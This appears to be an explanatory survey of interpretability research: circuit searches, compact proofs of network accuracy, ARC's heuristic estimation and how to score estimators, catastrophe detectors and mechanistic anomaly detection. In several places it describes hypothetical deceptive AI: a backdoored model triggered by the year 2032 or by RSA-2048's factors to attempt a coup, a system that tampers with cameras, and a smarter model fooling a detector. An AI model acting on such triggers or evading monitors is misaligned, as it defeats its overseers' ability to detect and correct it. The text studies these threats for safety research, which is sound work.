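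The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but the models may not use different mechanisms for them, because connections that the search selected for one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this happens because a model has several routes for the same computation. The search can remove one as long as another remains, and small differences in the inputs determine which one it keeps.

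As a check that the tests could detect a real difference, small networks were trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the rules. In the language models, the tests could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

The results also depended on which connections the tested circuits included. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search did not select. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made it hard to see how the circuits were related.

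*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which starts from the findings of Méloux and colleagues, reports that its own circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Different circuits for the same behavior can therefore be equivalent in one case and not in another, and only further tests of what the circuits do can show whether they are equivalent. If they are, it may not matter which one a researcher finds.

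### Explanations as proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a network is accurate. Accuracy is an expected output, since it is the probability of a right answer. They use the explanation to write a program that computes a number from the weights, and they prove that this number can never exceed the true accuracy. They then score the explanation on the accuracy that the proof guarantees and on the proof's length, measured by the number of operations the program needs.

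The experiments used 151 small transformers, the kind of network used for language models, trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. They all work in much the same way, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it and mostly copying the number with the most weight.

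Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. One checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. To cover the input [50, 12, 7, 30], it checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as [50, 12, 12, 30] and [50, 7, 7, 30]. If the network is right on all of these, its structure guarantees that it is right on the original input. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace parts of the network with simple approximations. The table gives averages for some of the strategies.

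| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for related terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the weighting of the numbers further | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input and still guarantees 95 percent. The shorter proofs guarantee much less because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out.

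For example, suppose one part of a network adds y to the output and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. Together they contribute nothing, but a proof that treats each part separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10. Correcting for a similar relation accounts for the difference between 34.9 and 70.2 percent in the table.

Errors with no pattern can't be corrected this way. A hundred unrelated errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

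Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee still tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the closeness of the match accounted for about 41 percent of the variation between networks.

### An estimate without a guarantee

Gross and colleagues suggest that heuristic estimates of typical errors might avoid the problem of worst-case noise. ARC, which funded their project, had already tried this on a similar task. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, analyzed a transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, so Wu measured the accuracy on a sample of 10,000. (Accuracy here means the average probability that the network gives to the right answer.)

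The estimator tracks how values are distributed inside the network, usually representing each distribution by ten numbers, and assumes values are independent where it does not track a relation between them. For the trained network, it estimated an accuracy of 0.99992, and the measured accuracy was 0.99990. To check that this wasn't luck, Wu added random noise to the weights to make 100 variants with different accuracies. The estimates for these variants averaged about 2.5 percentage points too high.

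A valid proof could never overestimate the accuracy, but Wu's method gave useful estimates without assuming the worst about unrelated errors. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the figures in the table. Dividing each distribution more finely consistently lowered the method's estimate. Wu suspected that the explanation would fail ARC's test of surprise accounting, because following it would involve more surprise than the number of parameters could justify.

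### Rival explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs have also helped compare explanations that different researchers proposed for the same networks. Given two permutations, or rearrangements, of a set of objects, these networks learned to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to test.

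Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued instead that the neurons respond to sets of permutations called cosets, such as all those that move a given object to a given position.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that accounts for both patterns. Each neuron's weights correspond to a pair of points from a set that the permutations rearrange. In the main example, the set has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. When the network has a neuron for every pair of points, the neurons' combined output has a symmetry that makes all input pairs equivalent.

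This symmetry makes a short proof possible. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and a single run is enough to check its accuracy on every input. The program then calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealized ones. It counts an input as correct only if the idealized network's lead for the right answer is larger than this possible difference.

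Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared the guarantees:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Use the coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| Use the new explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

With the new explanation, the guarantee was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 for the rest, which the average does not show. The researchers examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not follow the new explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. All 100 networks were almost perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the explanation fit only some of them.

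An explanation also cannot get a good score here by just stating the answer. The program has to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so it cannot rely on a claim that the accuracy is 100 percent.

A low score can reflect either a poor explanation or a poor conversion of the explanation into a proof. The coset explanation scored 0 percent even though every network in the study had the coset pattern. The pattern leaves many of the weights undetermined, and the proof had to assume the worst case for them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues say that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned this explanation into a proof, and that this step is necessarily informal.

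Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by changing values inside the networks and found no evidence against it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the explanation could not hold and got results in the same direction, so the tests support the explanation only weakly. A tight guarantee from a short proof is better evidence, because it is hard to get without identifying real structure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to measure the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

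### Explanations of AlgZoo networks

For the tiny networks in AlgZoo, ARC treats the estimate as the explanation. Hilton writes that explaining a trained network amounts to giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the error that training reduced. In practice, ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss. The networks that ARC has studied most read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

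The smallest of these networks takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has 10 parameters. Its output depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network would always be right if the coefficients were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so it makes mistakes when x₀ and x₁ are very close. Calculating the size of the area where these mistakes occur gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

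Surprise accounting also gives this explanation a length in bits, by counting how surprising the results of its checks are:

- Checking the signs of 10 parameters and the sizes of four takes 14 bits.
- Checking which coefficient is larger in each of four regions takes 4 bits.
- Checking that the coefficients are nearly equal in the other two regions takes 11 bits each, or 22 in total.

The sum is 40 bits, and almost nothing about the accuracy remains surprising after these checks. Hilton compares the 40 bits with how much selection of the weights training had to do, also measured in bits. Since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, 40 bits seems plausible, and ARC considers the network fully understood. Hilton calls the analysis fairly "brute force" because it goes through the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the same approach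 would not count as understanding a much deeper network.

A network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is correct 98.5 percent of the time. ARC has two estimates for this network, which take different amounts of computation because they use different approximate symmetries. ARC's methods are roughly as efficient as sampling on this network.

The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 99 percent. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, or adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy.

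Readers who tried the problem had similar difficulties. In the discussion *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, one reader gave formulas for four neurons' values that accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation, but said this was far from a complete explanation. Another reader described how the network encodes positions, and someone then asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy that used correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs. The second reader worked out linear formulas for the network's behavior given which neurons are active, but was unsure whether this met the request.

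To score a method on such a network, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights, as Wu did, and averaging the squared error over the resulting networks. Averaging over networks trained from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute.

### Whether cost or length breaks the ties

Researchers could not use accuracy to choose between the explanations of XOR, or between the coset explanation and its successor, because the networks were right on every input or almost every input. They ruled out some explanations of XOR by copying values between runs, and used proofs to distinguish between the rival explanations of the permutation networks.

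Measuring the length of proofs makes some further choices between them possible. If length were ignored, running every input would always be the best proof. Measuring length also shows that some proofs give weaker guarantees than others of similar length. Among those that needed about 2²¹ operations for the four-number task, the average guarantee ranged from nearly 0 to 70 percent.

But two measures, such as accuracy and computation, can also conflict. One proof guarantees 95 percent accuracy in about 2²⁵ operations, and another guarantees 70 percent in about a sixteenth as many. Choosing between them requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for less computation. Surprise accounting avoids this choice because it gives a single total. It would still probably give the same total to two explanations of XOR that differ only in which neuron holds a OR b, since they involve the same steps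 and predict the same outputs.

A proof about the whole network might still break this tie, because it has to account for every neuron, including those the explanation does not mention. If a network has two routes to the same result, the best explanation for such a proof might describe both. This would be difficult to test on the XOR networks. They are small enough for researchers to list thousands of explanations, but there are only four inputs to check, so hardly any explanation could make the proof shorter.

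## The choices that a numerical target leaves to people

Anyone who compares proofs by accuracy and length has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof. Before scoring an estimator, people also have to choose which inputs to average over, what output to measure, how to measure error, how much computation to allow and which part of the input to hold fixed. Changing any of these choices can turn a good score into a bad one, even if the network stays the same.

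### How each choice changes the verdict

A network's failure rate can be close to zero on one distribution of inputs and 1 on another. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* uses the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose the model always fails when it detects this and never fails otherwise. If one test prompt in a billion indicates that the year is 2032, the model's expected failure rate on the test prompts is 10⁻⁹. On prompts that people write in 2032, the rate is 1. Both figures are exact, but a developer who accepts any rate below one in a million would release the model after calculating only the first.

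Some triggers are hard to include in any distribution. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, discusses one in a post also called *Low probability estimation*. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until it sees the factors and then attempt a coup. The probability that a random number of the right length is one of the factors is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, so even an estimator with no error would return a negligible risk. Matolcsi expects that training against such a tiny number would not change the model's plan. He writes that ARC acknowledged the problem but had no proposed solution.

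Using real prompts creates a different difficulty. In another of Matolcsi's examples, a model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. How they are related depends on what people type, so analyzing the model may not reveal it. ARC answered that an estimate only needs to reflect whatever the model has learned about the relation. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but doubts that such estimates could predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

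The choice of output matters even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a chess network wins 40 percent of its games, draws 40 percent and loses 20 percent. An explanation that counts every draw as a loss still gives the right win rate. But if the output is the network's average score, with half a point for a draw, the explanation gives 0.4 instead of the true value, 0.6.

The choice of error measure can reverse the ranking of estimates. The table compares three estimates of the probability of an event whose true probability is one in a million. The last column uses the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton chose for their experiments on rare outputs. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it equals p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

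| Estimate | Squared error | Wrong by a factor of | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 × 10⁻¹² | infinity | infinite |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.998 × 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 992 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.00 × 10⁻¹² | 3 | 0.43 |

Squared error ranks the estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ last, and measures based on the ratio rank it first. Percentage error also ranks it last, because an estimate of 0 is wrong by 100 percent and an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ by 200 percent. If people use the model a billion times, the event should happen about 1,000 times. The three estimates imply 0, 1 and 3,000 occurrences, so a developer deciding whether to worry about the event would prefer the estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

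A ratio is not always the better measure of error. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁵, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but at either probability the event will almost certainly never happen in a billion uses. Which errors matter depends on what someone plans to do with the estimate.

The computational budget can also determine which method is more accurate. Suppose the event has a probability of one in a thousand, and a mechanistic method estimates it to within 20 percent using as much computation as 1,000 runs, but doesn't improve with more. Sampling has a typical error of about 100 percent with 1,000 runs, 32 percent with 10,000 and 10 percent with 100,000. The mechanistic method is therefore more accurate at 10,000 runs, the budget Matolcsi uses in describing ARC's problem, but less accurate at 100,000.

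Whether an estimator passes can depend on how people choose the contexts. Suppose the model that fails only in 2032 is given prompts spread evenly over the ten years from 2023 to 2032. An estimator that ignores the date returns a failure rate of 0.1 for every context. If the context is the prompt's topic, and topics are unrelated to dates, every estimate is exactly right. If the context is the year, the estimate is off by 0.9 for 2032 and by 0.1 for each other year, so the mean squared error is 0.09. The output never varies within a year, so the error allowed under the matching sampling principle is zero, and the estimator fails at every budget.

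### What a catastrophe detector measures

These choices matter most for the catastrophe detector, the program C that returns 1 if it classifies a model's output as catastrophic. Once C is fixed, C(M(x)) has an exact average, but this is the average of C's classifications, which may be wrong.

Suppose that on a million inputs the model causes 100 catastrophes, and that C flags 60 of them along with 40 harmless outputs. The average of C is then 100 in a million, which happens to equal the true rate of catastrophe. If training removes everything that C flags, the average falls to 0 and an estimator that returns 0 has no error, even though the 40 catastrophes that C missed remain.

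In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggested building a detector from many copies of GPT-5 that investigate a model's outputs together. It conceded that the detector would be imperfect and that a smarter model could learn to fool it. Matolcsi writes that while he worked at ARC, the team often assumed a detector that was reliable but too slow to run on every output, such as a weaker, trusted model that reasons for a very long time. A reliable detector as fast as the model would leave no problem to solve, because it could block every catastrophic output. Assuming a slow detector makes the target precise, but people still have to decide whether to trust the weaker model. Matolcsi adds that it is unclear whether a trustworthy model would stay trustworthy after debating with copies of itself for that long.

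Winer, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2026 overview of its research, says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. ARC needs a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, even if nobody could run it in practice. Winer would like an AI system to leave hard questions to the user's future self. The function would then have to distinguish between improving the world and persuading the user that it has improved.

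A commenter on *Returning to ARC* thinks this difficulty comes before any of ARC's technical problems. Following an instruction literally can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. Formal methods can establish whether a system accessed forbidden data, but someone has to choose that question first. Paul Christiano, who wrote the post as ARC's executive director, replied that ARC was starting with questions about computations, which have precise meanings, and would later move to observable events with straightforward definitions. He has only an incomplete proposal for properties with no good definition.

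### Judging a standard and judging each case

People can use judgment to choose a standard without using it every time they apply the standard. The definition of computability is an example. Mathematicians had an informal idea of a function that a person can compute by following fixed rules. The class now called the primitive recursive functions includes nearly everything people compute in practice, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function outside it that was clearly computable in the informal sense. This showed that the class was too narrow, and the informal judgment was the only evidence.

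In 1936 Alan Turing analyzed what a person can do with pencil, paper and fixed rules, and defined computability by a simple machine that does the same. He acknowledged that any argument for such a definition must ultimately appeal to intuition. But definitions by Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel, which looked different, turned out to include exactly the same functions. After that, mathematicians could prove results about computability without consulting their intuitions again. For example, in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution.

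Research on default reasoning never had a numerical target. For each new example, such as the Yale shooting problem, people had to decide what a sensible person would conclude, and theorists then adjusted their logics to match.

Heuristic estimation resembles computability in that, once researchers have made the choices above, a program can score estimates for thousands of random networks without anyone judging which ones look reasonable. The comparison also fits ARC's decision to abandon accuracy as a criterion. Like Ackermann's function in computability, the strange estimates for permanents showed that an early formal definition did not capture what people meant.

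People have to choose a new distribution and a new detector for every application. A distribution suitable for a chatbot would be wrong for a system that runs a power grid. Turing's definition also leaves people to decide which functions to compute. Choosing a question is different from judging whether an answer is correct, so the need for these choices alone doesn't make heuristic estimation like default reasoning.

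The comparison with computability is weaker in other respects. No group of independent definitions has converged on one idea of a good heuristic argument, and "mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. ARC's work also rests on its no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi describes the team going through famous theorems and conjectures one at a time, looking for a short heuristic argument for each.

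ARC usually found a simple argument, but Matolcsi was not convinced by its arguments for two theorems. One is that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, and the other is a formula for the number of ways to write a number as a sum of four squares. ARC found no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that whenever n is a multiple of four, there is an n-by-n table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true. According to Matolcsi, ARC was more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

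This looks like default reasoning. The researchers had no formal language for the arguments and no definition of simplicity, so they had to decide in each case whether an argument was short and convincing enough. Failing to find such an argument does not refute the principle, because someone may still find one. By contrast, measurements could refute a claim by ARC that a particular algorithm beats sampling on random networks.

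### The critique of explaining everything

Matolcsi's main criticism is that the true average of a network's output does not determine which facts about the network need an explanation. Given the input "Barack", GPT-2 outputs "Obama". The reason is American political history, which the network doesn't contain, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pattern as a brute fact about the training data, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if an explanation may also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" as a brute fact, it is useless for detecting a model that is only pretending to be nice. He saw no principled way to separate the two cases.

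He also argues that an explanation that is better by ordinary standards can be worse for safety. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned any theory connecting them. Most people would prefer an explanation that derives both facts from gravity. But a search that rewarded such connections could spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the parts of the model that might contain deception. Leake (1991) raised a similar concern about theories of explanation in general, questioning criteria that ignore the explainer's purpose.

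Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about 0 percent, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. One reply to his post was that training already solves the problem he describes. Networks learn a workable division between facts to memorize and facts to derive from others without anyone specifying it, and a similar process might work for explanations. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find whatever improves performance. The search for explanations would also have to expose scheming that doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it.

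An ARC researcher first suggested postponing the issue. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it, because realistic models learn from real data.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to accept some things about pure computations as brute facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. The researcher found that worrying, because one could then also accept "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact. ARC now aims to explain everything about a pure computation, including how much losing a queen reduces a chess network's chance of winning, and to accept brute facts only about input data from an unknown source.

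For the input data, the researcher proposes preferring simple facts rather than drawing a line between two kinds of fact. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, and only a tiny part of the network's parameters represents it. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple hypotheses would exclude it as an assumption about the data.

If this works, one rule about simplicity would replace separate judgments about each fact, the kind of progress Turing's definition brought to computability. But ARC has not tested the rule. The researcher wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first, and Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet do this even for the simplest networks. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond to the researcher's update in detail.

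### Whether prediction is enough

One could accept much of this criticism and still argue that safety only requires good predictions. Christiano comes close to this view in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*. His estimator would never report that a chess model is "not trying", but it would return a lower chance of winning in games where the model isn't trying. Similarly, the estimated probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong should rise sharply when a model starts to take over. For someone who only needs such predictions, it doesn't matter which of the thousands of explanations of an XOR network is true, as long as they all give the same answers to the questions that person will ask.

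The opposing view comes from ARC's earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Suppose one plan locks the vault, another puts a photograph of the diamond in front of each camera, and the cameras show a diamond 99 percent of the time under either plan. The model can predict both averages perfectly, but the averages don't show which plan keeps the diamond safe. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the same concern about AI systems that choose actions by their predicted results, which may only appear to be good.

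Some explanations do not help with this either. Matolcsi notes that people reasonably expect full shelves in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill them. Similarly, one could explain the camera images by saying that a competent AI system has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. But this explanation would be equally true whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

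ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a purely computational example of how an average can be right without identifying the reason for each case. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. In the example, scientists notice that activity at one sensor sometimes precedes activity at another by 100 steps. A simple argument based on gliders gives a rate of about 40 in a million steps for this. Even if that rate were exactly right, it would not show which of the 40 cases were due to gliders and which to coincidence. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists checking whether a particular case is "because of" an explanation as a separate challenge from finding the explanation.

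Deciding what counts as the same reason can require a new judgment each time. In Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), an AI system has always protected a diamond in a vault by ordinary means. Then a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the system fights them off by building its own swarm. The diamond is still in the vault, but it is hard to say whether that is for the usual reason. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings an unfamiliar drill, while his colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. He also suggests that a scheming model that finally attacks its users may be acting for its usual reason, because it has always done whatever would gain it power.

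ARC had an idea for replacing these judgments with a rule that would delete half of a system's actions and flag the system if the cameras then disagreed. If the system had tampered with two cameras, the deletion might leave one showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. If it had honestly guarded the diamond, the deletion might let the robber take it, but the cameras would still agree. The rule fails if the robber also tries to tamper with the cameras and the system defends them, because the deletion would then leave one camera unprotected and the rule would flag an honest system. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledged this and had no solution.

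Experiments on simpler versions of the problem have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), detectors that used a model's internal features to flag cases unlike those in training worked well on some tasks but not all.

Asking better questions closes part of the gap between prediction and reasons. The two plans for the vault produce the same camera images, but an investigator who opened the vault would find the diamond under only one of them. Predicting what the investigator would find therefore distinguishes the plans. Christiano thinks that reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what alignment needs. He grants that they would not expose a takeover that no investigation could detect. He thinks exposing one would require referring to the causes of what people observe, for example by defining the diamond's presence as whatever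 normally produces the camera images.

The choice between interpretations of the XOR network would matter to someone who wanted an alarm of this kind. Two interpretations that agree on all four inputs can still predict different outputs if a fault gives the last neuron a combination of values that never normally occurs. If each interpretation had its own alarm, exactly one of the two would then go off, whichever value the network returned.
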